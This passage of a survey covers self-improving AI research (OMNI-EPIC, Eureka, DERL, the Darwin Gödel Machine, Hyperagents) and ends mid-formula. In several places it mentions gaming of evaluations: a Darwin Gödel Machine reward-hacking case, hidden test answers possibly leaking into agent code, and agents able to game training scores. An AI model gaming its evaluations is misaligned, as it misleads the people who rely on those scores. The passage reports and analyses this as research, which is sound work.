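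In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code for checking them. The comparison there is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on tasks it had sampled. The two baselines drew random sequences of up to ten conditions, and most of these sequences were too hard. In one example, GPT-4 suggested finding the coffee machine. Part of the gap between 13 and 2 must therefore come from proposing easier tasks, which is useful but isn't the same as proposing more interesting ones.

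### OMNI-EPIC: one task through the whole cycle

Even in the kitchen, OMNI could use only the objects and actions that its simulator already had. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models write the whole environment, including the reward, as Python code. Task 4, generated in a run with a simulated R2D2 robot, shows how the cycle works.

The system keeps an archive of the tasks that robots have solved and those they have failed, each with an English description and its code. In this run the archive began with three descriptions written by people, including one for crossing a colourful bridge with gaps. The first task the system generated was to cross a bridge without gaps whose five segments moved up and down, and a robot learned to do it.

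To create a new task, the system picks an archived task at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and gives them to the task generator. The generator is a language model prompted to propose a task that is new, interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks rather than contrasting ones so that old tasks can serve as stepping stones. Here the generator combined the two bridges into a rainbow bridge with both gaps and moving segments.

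A second language model, the environment generator, turns the description into code with four main functions:

- `reset` puts the robot on the start platform.
- `step` applies the robot's action and moves the six bridge segments, each three metres long, up and down.
- `reward` gives a point for every time step the robot stays above platform level and takes one away if it is below. It also pays for speed towards the far platform.
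- `terminated` ends the attempt if the robot drops below the start platform.

If the code fails to compile, the error message goes back to the generator, which gets up to five tries before the system drops the task.

The environment generator also writes a separate success check, because a reward that helps a robot learn can be a poor test of whether it has finished. In the rainbow bridge task, for example, a robot that never left the start platform would keep earning the point for staying up. The success check requires the robot to be within 25 centimetres of the centre of the far platform.

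The code for this bridge contains a mistake. The segments and gaps add up to 23 metres, but the platforms are 22 metres apart, so the last segment overlaps the far platform by a metre. The success check measures only horizontal distance, so it can count a robot as having arrived while it is still on the moving segment. The mistake matters little here, but the compile check cannot catch mistakes of this kind because the code still runs.

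Before any training, the system retrieves the archived tasks closest to the new one and asks a language model again whether the new task is interestingly different from them. The generator saw only part of the archive, so it may have reinvented an existing task. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then checks the literature.

The rainbow bridge passed, so a robot trained on it with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment and practises inside that model. Training started from a copy of the policy (the trained controller) for the most similar solved task, the bridge with moving segments. The robot learned to cross, and the system added the task to the archive as solved. If the robot had failed, the environment generator would have revised the reward or simplified the world. After a set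 number of failed attempts, the system would have archived the task as unsolved.

Unsolved tasks also influence later ones. In the same run, a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks did not involve pushing. After another robot failed an obstacle course, the system produced one with fewer obstacles.

### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments found

Robots in that run learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second interestingness check rejected only one task. That count isn't enough to tell whether the generator rarely repeated itself or the check was lenient.

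Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge whether robots had completed their tasks. These judgments agreed with the generated success checks 72.7% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be human errors, but the archive probably still contains a fair number of mislabeled tasks, and the system builds later tasks on those labels. The process also favors lax success checks, because the system revises a failed task until a robot passes or the attempts run out.

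For a longer run of 200 iterations, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that robots could solve every task, so the run doesn't show what a robot could learn from the tasks. The seeds contained no moving objects, but the system invented an impressive variety of tasks, including ones with a dodgeball arena, a conveyor belt and a restaurant where the robot must clear tables without breaking dishes. The R2D2 robot can only stand still, drive forwards or backwards, turn either way and jump, and it is hard to see how it would stack plates. Another task, cleaning up a construction site, requires the robot to pick up bricks and planks, but its code counts any contact with the debris as picking it up.

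The researchers tested whether the archive and the interestingness judgement matter by comparing the full system with two ablations (versions with a part removed). One had no archive, and the other had neither the request for interesting tasks nor the second check. They converted each task's text and code into a point on a plane, divided the plane into cells, and counted how many cells each version filled. The full system filled significantly more cells than either ablation, but each version was run only three times. With so few runs, an exact form of their statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if the full system fills more cells in every comparison.

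The other measure counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting given the tasks already solved. The full system again did significantly better, over five runs per version, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. This comparison is partly circular because a language model's ratings of interestingness helped both to select the tasks and to score them, which puts a version without that selection at a disadvantage. Ratings from people would have been a better test.

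All the tasks ran in one physics simulator, PyBullet. Faldor and colleagues say the system could in principle create any computable environment if it were free to write or install its own simulators. They can't rule out that some tasks resemble ones in the language model's training data, although they searched online and did not find the same environments. Each task got its own specialist robot, so the experiments don't show that a single agent becomes more capable as the archive grows.

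### The judge stays fixed

OMNI-EPIC writes a new reward and a new success check for every task, but it never changes its way of deciding which tasks are worth doing. The same language model with the same prompt makes that decision throughout the run. Its verdicts shift as the archive fills, since a second rainbow bridge is less interesting than the first, but the standard behind them does not. If the model has a weakness for elaborate descriptions or for football, nothing in the cycle corrects it. (SAGA and other later systems write their own objectives too.)

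Zhang and colleagues warned that if someone trained a task generator to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting, the ratings might become unreliable, and they proposed updating the judge with human feedback. OMNI-EPIC puts less optimization pressure on its judge because it uses the verdicts to accept or reject tasks but doesn't train the generator on them.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a language model predicts what a person would want to learn next, which may not be what helps a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge. They add that the model can't inspect how close the learner is to a discovery, and they doubt that it can distinguish a promising direction from a dead end in fields that people haven't explored.

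### Interestingness as expected compression progress

Their alternative, from May 2026, builds on Schmidhuber's older idea that learning is a form of compression. A learner that finds a pattern in its data can describe the data in fewer bits, even after counting the bits needed to describe the pattern. The number of bits saved is called compression progress. It measures only what the learner has already gained, but a system choosing its next task needs to estimate what it could still gain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected *future* compression progress, and ask whether past progress can predict it.

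Let $B$ be everything the system has learned so far, in compressed form, and $o$ a new object, such as a dataset or a task. Joined, they form the string $x = Bo$. $K^r(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps. If $r$ is small, the program has to contain $x$ more or less verbatim. With more steps, a shorter program may be able to compute $x$ from a pattern, and $K^r(x)$ drops. For example, a short formula can replace a long list of the digits of π if there is time to run it. An object is interesting if $K^r(x)$ will drop further as $r$ increases.

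The main result concerns how long the search has gone without a drop. Suppose the system has examined patterns of up to $t$ bits, and the last one that helped had $\hat m$ bits. Then, for long enough stagnation and up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the data,

$$P(\text{another drop}) \approx 2^{-(t-\hat m)}$$

Each further bit without a discovery halves the chance of another discovery, so ten such bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The number and size of earlier discoveries hardly matter, but OMNI's measure of learning progress depends on how much the success rate has changed. If the theory carries over to agents, OMNI should give more weight to how recently a task produced an improvement.

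The formula depends on an assumption about what data the world contains. It holds whether short strings or strings with short programs are assumed to be more likely, although expected progress is much larger in the second case. If the assumption also penalizes programs that take long to run, expected future progress is close to zero. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the running times in their theory, which are far too long for any physical computer. They confirmed the general trends on three very simple kinds of universal computer, including the cellular automaton Rule 110.

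One objection is that the rule ignores what the object is about. A mathematician may see promise in a problem because it resembles others that turned out well. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that such knowledge amounts to a better-informed assumption about the data, which a system could acquire over time. For now, though, their rule needs a record of effort on the object, and a newly generated task has none. A language model seems better suited to suggesting new tasks, while recent progress can help decide which of them deserve more training.

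### Eureka: revising a reward from training records

OMNI-EPIC changes a reward mainly when a robot fails. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, made the rewriting of rewards the whole method. For a given robot task they look for the reward code $R$ that maximizes

$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training with reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ scores how well that policy does the task. $F$ is the evaluation objective and never changes. It is often a bare success-or-failure signal, which is too sparse to learn from, so engineers normally write a more detailed reward by trial and error.

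Eureka gives GPT-4 the environment's source code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Eureka trains a separate policy on each one, keeps the program with the highest $F$, and sends GPT-4 a record of that training run that lists the value of every part of the reward at regular intervals. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions. Five rounds per search and five searches per task produce 400 reward programs for each task.

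In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run. The reward had one exponential term for forward speed and another for keeping the torso high. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 noted that the posture term had little effect. It divided the speed by 5 inside the exponential, which reduces a value of 204 to about 3. It also rescaled the posture term and added a penalty for energy use. The humanoid's score under $F$ rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

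This is an early case of a language model revising an objective from telemetry. When Ma and colleagues left the separate parts of the reward out of the telemetry and sent GPT-4 only the values of $F$, the average normalized score fell by 28.6% on the benchmark where they tested this. Eureka's rewards beat those written by expert researchers on 83% of 29 tasks, but Eureka had the advantage of searching hundreds of candidates against the same $F$ that decided the comparison.

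In a further experiment, a person watched the humanoid and described what to improve, in place of the automatic record. The resulting gait was slightly slower, but it looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the best one from the automatic search. A fixed $F$ can miss such qualities, and although Eureka can repair a reward that serves $F$ badly, it can't detect what $F$ itself leaves out.

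### DERL: training the model that writes the reward

GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout Eureka, so it learns from earlier attempts only through its prompt. DERL, the system in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), also trains the reward writer, a small language model with half a billion parameters. This model combines a few ready-made signals $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ using weights and arithmetic, rather than writing free-form code.

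For agents in text-based worlds, $g_1$ is the score for success, and $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the scores for the first, middle and last thirds of the agent's steps. One possible reward is $g_1 + g_2 \cdot g_3/2 - g_4/3$. An agent that succeeds and scores 0.5, 1 and 0 on the three thirds receives $1 + 0.25 - 0 = 1.25$.

Each proposed reward $\phi$ trains an agent, and that agent's score on validation tasks, $v(\phi)$, becomes the proposer's own reward. The update follows the gradient

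$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \pi_\psi}\big[\, v(\phi)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi) \,\big]$$

where $\psi$ stands for the proposer's weights and $\pi_\psi(\phi)$ for the probability that it writes $\phi$. In practice, DERL compares each $v(\phi)$ with the average of its group, so rewards that produced better agents than the rest become more likely.

Cheng and colleagues compared DERL with two fixed proposers on school maths problems, using the same search budget. An agent trained on DERL's best reward solved 79.2% of the test problems. The best reward from GPT-4o, prompted in the style of Eureka, gave 77.2%, random search gave 76.5%, and rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. The differences are small, but DERL's proposals improved over the rounds while GPT-4o's stayed about the same.

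The gains were larger in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. On task types the agents had not trained on, those rewarded only for success solved 29.7% of tasks, those trained with the best hand-designed reward solved 56.3%, and those trained with DERL solved 65.0%. A variant of DERL that kept training its best agent and chose a new reward each round reached 76.4%.

When the researchers reversed the sign of one signal, so that it penalized correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. DERL can thus correct a badly chosen signal, but people still have to supply the signals, and every proposed reward requires a training run.

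### InterEvolve: new rewards without retraining

In *InterEvolve* (October 2026), Xu, Bian and colleagues removed most of the work of testing a new reward. They trained one controller for a humanoid robot on recordings of people handling objects and then froze it. The controller can respond to a new reward immediately. It uses the reward to score a stored bank of robot and object positions, averages its internal features with most weight on the high-scoring positions, and uses that average to steer the robot. Testing a new reward therefore takes a batch of simulated attempts and no training.

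A language model writes the reward as a program with several stages, such as walking up to a box, touching it and pushing it. Each stage has its own reward and a condition for moving to the next. The model revises this structure, and a numerical optimizer tunes the weights and thresholds. A revised program replaces the current best only if the improvement is larger than the random variation between repeated tests.

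After tuning, programs written by people succeeded in 18.0% of attempts across eight families of tasks, and the language model's first drafts succeeded in 34.6%. Several rounds of revision raised the success rate to 86.5%. Tuning alone did little for the drafts, so most of the improvement came from changing what the program rewarded and in what order. Limiting programs to one stage lowered the success rate to 44.7%. One task required the robot to rotate a box on the spot, which none of its training data showed. A reward written by a person failed, but the evolved program got the robot to walk around the box and pull it along.

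InterEvolve also saves finished programs in a library for later tasks. On three harder tasks that combined earlier skills, such as carrying a box, putting it down and kicking it, the robot succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts with the library and 1 of 30 without it. The old programs almost never solved the carry-and-kick task unchanged, so the benefit came from revising them.

The language model can't make the task easier by changing the test of success. At the start, a separate step turns the request into a list of criteria, for example that the box reaches the mark, the robot stays upright and its hands don't touch the box. The list then stays fixed. A robot that stands still meets 49.1% of the criteria on average, so Xu and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if it meets all of them. But because the list is fixed, every later round improves the program for the wrong task if the first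 step misreads the request.

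## Coding agents that rewrite their own code, 2024 to 2026

In OMNI-EPIC, Eureka and InterEvolve, language models rewrote tasks and rewards for robots, but the human-written harness around the language model did not change. A harness is also a program, and from 2023 on several groups let language models rewrite harnesses.

### Forerunners: STOP and ADAS

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started from a short program called an improver, which takes some code and a way of scoring it, queries a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own code, using a meta-utility that measures how well an improver optimizes code for other tasks. GPT-4 proposed some scaffolding techniques that researchers had introduced only after its training data ended. In their experiments, the loop helped with GPT-4 but not with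 the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so a harness probably can't improve itself this way unless its base model already edits code fairly well.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) added an archive of earlier agents. A meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, writes it as a Python function and checks twice that it is new. The system then scores the new agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The agents in the archive can keep improving, but the meta agent that writes them never changes.

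Ren and colleagues describe another early system, Gödel Agent, which patches its own code in memory while it runs. Like STOP, it can rewrite itself but has no archive to branch from. ADAS has an archive but can't rewrite its meta agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with benchmark tests.

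The research focuses on coding because a coding agent is itself code. The whole design depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at fixing other people's programs will also get better at editing its own.

The first agent in the archive was deliberately bare. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing a file or overwriting it completely. Each round then went as follows:

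1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's source code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request on a software project.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
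4. **Test.** The child tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents try another 140.
5. **Keep or discard.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In step 2, o1 also receives the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never has access to when it works on a task. An edit could therefore put the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the logs and modifications and found no sign of this.

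The odds in step 1 depend on an agent's score $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, and on the number $n_i$ of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that have had few children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 50% and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another scores 40% and has none, which gives it a weight of 0.27. The last scores 20%, also without children, and gets 0.05. The 40% agent then becomes the parent about 65% of the time, the top scorer 24% and the weakest agent 11%. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it solves every task.

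The agents cannot edit this rule or the archive, and the benchmark also stays the same.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix real problems reported in Python projects. Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages, and the agents used o3-mini as their base model when tested on it.

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among human-designed open-source agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, the best scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the lower final score on the full benchmark suggests that some of the gain on the 50 tasks came from selecting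 an agent that happened to do well on them. All these scores are from spring 2025 and used base models that are now old. Today's coding agents do far better, so the comparisons between versions of the system are of more lasting interest than the scores themselves.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
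| No self-improvement: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration: the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because a single bad edit carried over to every later agent. Always choosing the top scorer worked better but finished about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent shows why, since it includes two agents, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both. The maze experiments showed the same stepping-stone effect.

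The evidence for self-improvement is weaker. SWE-bench scores still rose to 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits, so about two thirds of the gain didn't require changing the agent that makes the edits. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for either ablation, and some of its advantage may come from agents using more computation per task. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

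Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out a further problem: the two runs soon contain different agents, so the later editors and the original editor work on different programs. The 11-point difference shows that it helps to let the editor change over a whole run, but not that a later editor is better than an earlier one. To show that, researchers would have to give both editors the same program and the same budget, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. They found that only 4 of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure had run one.

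In DGM's full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each ablation. This is one more direct sign that DGM's agents became better editors, but the children being compared also had different parents.

### What the agents added to themselves

The edits behind the best SWE-bench agent look like ones a sensible programmer would have made early on. The original file tool could only show or overwrite a whole file. One edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines. A later edit replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one piece of text for another, and makes no change if the text to be replaced is missing or occurs more than once.

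Another edit made the agent check its own work. If an attempt changes nothing, or changes only test files, the agent resets the project and tries again with a note explaining what went wrong, up to three attempts in all. Other changes had the agent make several attempts at a task and ask a language model to pick the best one.

None of these ideas was new in 2025, but they are general, which makes them more likely to work with other models and benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues switched the best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model. Apparently the starting agent couldn't make use of the stronger model. With o3-mini, the best agent solved 33.0% and the starting agent 23.0%. The SWE-bench agent also outperformed the starting agent on Polyglot, scoring 28.9% to its 14.2%.

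Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot itself, its lead over the starting agent shrank when Claude models replaced o3-mini. It scored 33.3% against the starting agent's 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of these leads is about three tasks. Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but it seems more likely that the Polyglot run mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

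A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The expense depends mostly on the benchmark. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 with SWE-bench and about $5 with Polyglot.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judge an agent by its descendants

DGM favors parents with high scores, on the assumption that a good coder is also a good self-modifier. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. In the finished family trees from several systems, they compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For DGM's trees, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so a high score is only a weak sign that an agent will have good descendants.

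They propose to judge an agent by its clade, the biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. (Julian Huxley's use of the term gave the system its name.) The quantity they want is

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search and $U(a')$ is how well a member performs. CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, and in words it is how good the best agent in this family will probably turn out to be. Nobody can know that during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

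$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{S}{S+F}$$

Here $S$ is the number of tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed, and $F$ is the number they have failed.

Here is a small tree with made-up figures. Agents A and B are children of the same starting agent, and each has two children of its own. Every agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Tests passed | Own score | Passed by the whole clade | Estimated CMP |
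| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 of 20 | 60% | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| A1, child of A | 7 of 20 | 35% | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| A2, child of A | 5 of 20 | 25% | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| B | 9 of 20 | 45% | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| B1, child of B | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| B2, child of B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 11 of 20 | 55% |

A has the best score in the tree, but both of its children score lower, perhaps because A relies on a complicated workflow that its descendants keep breaking. B has a mediocre score, and both of its children improve on it. DGM's rule would choose A about twice as often as B, since A scores higher and they have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B above A, and ranks B2 highest of all.

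It uses Thompson sampling, making one random draw around each agent's estimate and picking the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for agents that have had few tests, so they can be picked even when their estimates aren't the highest. Towards the end of the run the draws vary less, so the choice becomes less random.

At each step, the system also either creates a new agent or gives an existing one a single further task, rather than giving every new agent a full set of tests. It creates a new agent only when $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents so far, where $N$ is the number of tests, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. Agents that score well get most of the tests, so they count for more in the pooled figure. This pulls the figure towards the best members of the clade, as the definition of CMP requires.

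The estimate is still an average, so it will be low for an ancestor with one excellent descendant and ten poor ones. For an agent with no children, it is just the agent's own score, so the method can't identify promising new agents.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each self-modification uses one unit of it. The result is a good reason to target CMP, but it doesn't show how close the estimate comes to the true value.

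The estimate's correlation with the success of descendants was 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the calculation to avoid circularity. If every agent counts equally, regardless of how many tests its estimate is based on, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for DGM. Descendants' results therefore provide information that an agent's own score lacks, but the size of the advantage on SWE-bench depends on the weighting.

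They then compared three systems, giving each the same starting agent and 800 tests. The third was SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as editing its entire Python codebase.

| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | Processor hours, SWE-bench | Processor hours, Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
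| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | failed partway | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the new system beat DGM by two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The reduction in processor time is much larger, but part of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from using clades.

A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, starting from a better agent, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, excluding tasks that appear in both benchmarks. It solved 40.1% of the remaining tasks, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same base model. With the larger GPT-5 as its base model, it solved one task fewer than the best SWE-agent entry on these unseen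 tasks and one more on the full Lite set. The paper's claim of human-level design refers to this near-tie on one benchmark in October 2025.

### Hyperagents: making the meta agent editable

Both Gödel machines work only if the benchmark tests the skill that self-modification needs. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't make an agent better at editing Python. DGM's agents also can't change the diagnosis step, whose instructions people wrote specifically for coding.

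*Hyperagents*, which appeared in March 2026 and was revised that November, removed both restrictions. Jenny Zhang, the first author of OMNI and *Darwin Gödel Machine*, wrote it with a new group of colleagues. In a hyperagent, the task agent and the meta agent share one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself. *Hyperagents* kept DGM's archive and used a similar rule for choosing parents.

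The starting program was again very simple, so anything more elaborate had to develop during the run. The task agent made one call to a language model. The meta agent received the locations of the code and past results, the number of rounds left, and a single instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

On Polyglot, five runs raised the median score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. This is roughly as large a gain as DGM's, although nobody had designed the system for coding. Two other kinds of task were further from programming:

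- **Paper review.** The agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
- **Robot rewards.** The agent writes a reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, as in Eureka. It practises on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asks for a reward that gets the robot's body as high as possible.

The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs. "Adapted by hand" means people rewrote DGM's diagnosis step for the new tasks.

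| Task | Starting agent | Original DGM | DGM adapted by hand | Hyperagents | Solution designed by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper review (share correct) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Robot rewards (task score) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Hyperagents clearly outperformed the original DGM. Its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the fair conclusion is that it performed no worse than that version without needing human adaptation.

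The starting agent scored 0.00 in paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An agent that accepted 99% of the papers scored 0.49, so the real improvement is from about 0.5 to 0.71, rather than from 0.00.

In the robot task, the obvious reward function rewards height, and a robot trained on it stands as tall as it can and stays there. Jumping would get its body higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which briefly lowers its score. Hyperagents almost always arrived at rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often got stuck on rewards that only made it stand.

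Both ablations did badly. With a fixed meta agent, the median was 0.00 in paper review and 0.21 for robot rewards. Without the archive, the medians were 0.00 and 0.12.

### Testing the meta agent separately

A better final score doesn't show which half of the program improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the meta agent's skill directly:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A'} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

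A frozen meta agent starts from a task agent $A$ and may produce up to $k$ new task agents $A'$. It is measured by how much the best new task agent improves on $A$. In practice, the researchers picked the best one on validation tasks and measured its improvement on separate test tasks.

Zhang and colleagues used a task that none of the earlier runs had included, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, with $k = 50$. They selected hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards by how much each one's descendants had improved on it, multiplying the improvement by 0.6 for each generation. A child that was 10 points better counted for 6 points, and a grandchild that was 10 points better counted for 3.6. This resembles the Huxley-Gödel Machine's idea, but rewards the descendants' improvement instead of their high average.

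They then transferred either half of the program, both or neither, and used the original version for whatever they left out.

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | Lowest and highest of 5 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Comparing the "nothing" and "meta agent only" rows is effectively a swap test, because both runs start with the same task agent and get the same number of rounds. This comparison is the best evidence so far that one of these systems became better at making improvements.

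There are two reasons for caution. First, the starting score was again zero because of the output format, so some of the 0.62 must come from fixing the format. That can't fully explain the transfer, though, because the hand-adapted DGM had also overcome the format problem in paper review, and its agents gained nothing when Zhang and colleagues moved them to mathematics. Second, the computation used in 50 rounds can vary, because an evolved meta agent may call the language model more often in each round. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends plotting improvement against evaluation calls, tokens and computing time, and Zhang and colleagues agree that matching computation would be a natural next step.

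The head start also shrank over time. After 200 rounds with an editable meta agent, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.64 on mathematics grading, which was not significantly different from the 0.61 reached by runs that began from scratch. In a further run, the system started from ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-written grader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly by recognizing more of the partly correct solutions.

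### What the meta agents learned to do

The transferred meta agents' skill came partly from the memory and performance tracking they had built in earlier runs. In one such memory, notes on the paper reviewer described version 55 as the most accurate so far but too harsh, and version 64 as better balanced. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, which the agent attributed to an overcorrection in version 65. The plan for the next version was to combine the strictness of version 55 with the balance of version 64.

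Another addition was an automatic warning for when nearly all answers were the same. After the warning flagged the reviewer that accepted 99% of papers, corrections raised its accuracy from 49% to 63%. Some meta agents also planned according to how many rounds remained, making bold changes early and small ones near the end.

Professional prompt engineers do all of these things. The new finding is that a system told only to modify the code started doing them too, and that doing so helped on a task it hadn't seen.

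### What stays fixed

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and control flow, how it reads the model's output, and how often it calls the model. It cannot change:

- the evaluator
- the task data
- the base model
- the number of rounds
- the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment

Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts to keep runs comparable and to make it harder for agents to game the evaluation. They also kept the test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the training score. (DGM had already produced a case of reward hacking, which a later section describes.)

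In the side experiment, the system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent could rewrite the rule. In every run it came up with a version of the upper confidence bound, a classic formula that adds a bonus for agents with few children to each agent's score:

$$\text{score} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{total children}+1)}{\text{own children}+1}}$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus matters. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and some raised $c$ by 40% when the scores in the archive stopped varying.

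Random choice scored an average of 0.428 across paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.491 for the editable rule and 0.532 for the rule written by people. None of the differences was significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the evolved rules were too complicated and too sensitive. A selection rule is also hard to learn within one run, because its effect becomes clear only over many rounds and each run gives the agent just one history to learn from.

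Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest the fixed tasks and fixed evaluation signal may be responsible, and propose letting the tasks, evaluators and search strategy evolve along with the agents.

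## Editing the harness from run records, 2026

Unlike a hyperagent, which may rewrite its own improvement procedure, most harness loops from 2026 keep that procedure much as people wrote it. Research on these loops addresses the more practical problem of turning logs into useful edits. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Harness* that a single test of one harness can produce 10 million tokens of diagnostic records. The cause of a failure may lie many steps before the error that ended the run.

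### Finding out why runs fail

One method is to group failures by type. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, (a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) give each failed run $r_i$ a label with three parts:

$$\phi(r_i) = (c_i, q_i, m_i)$$

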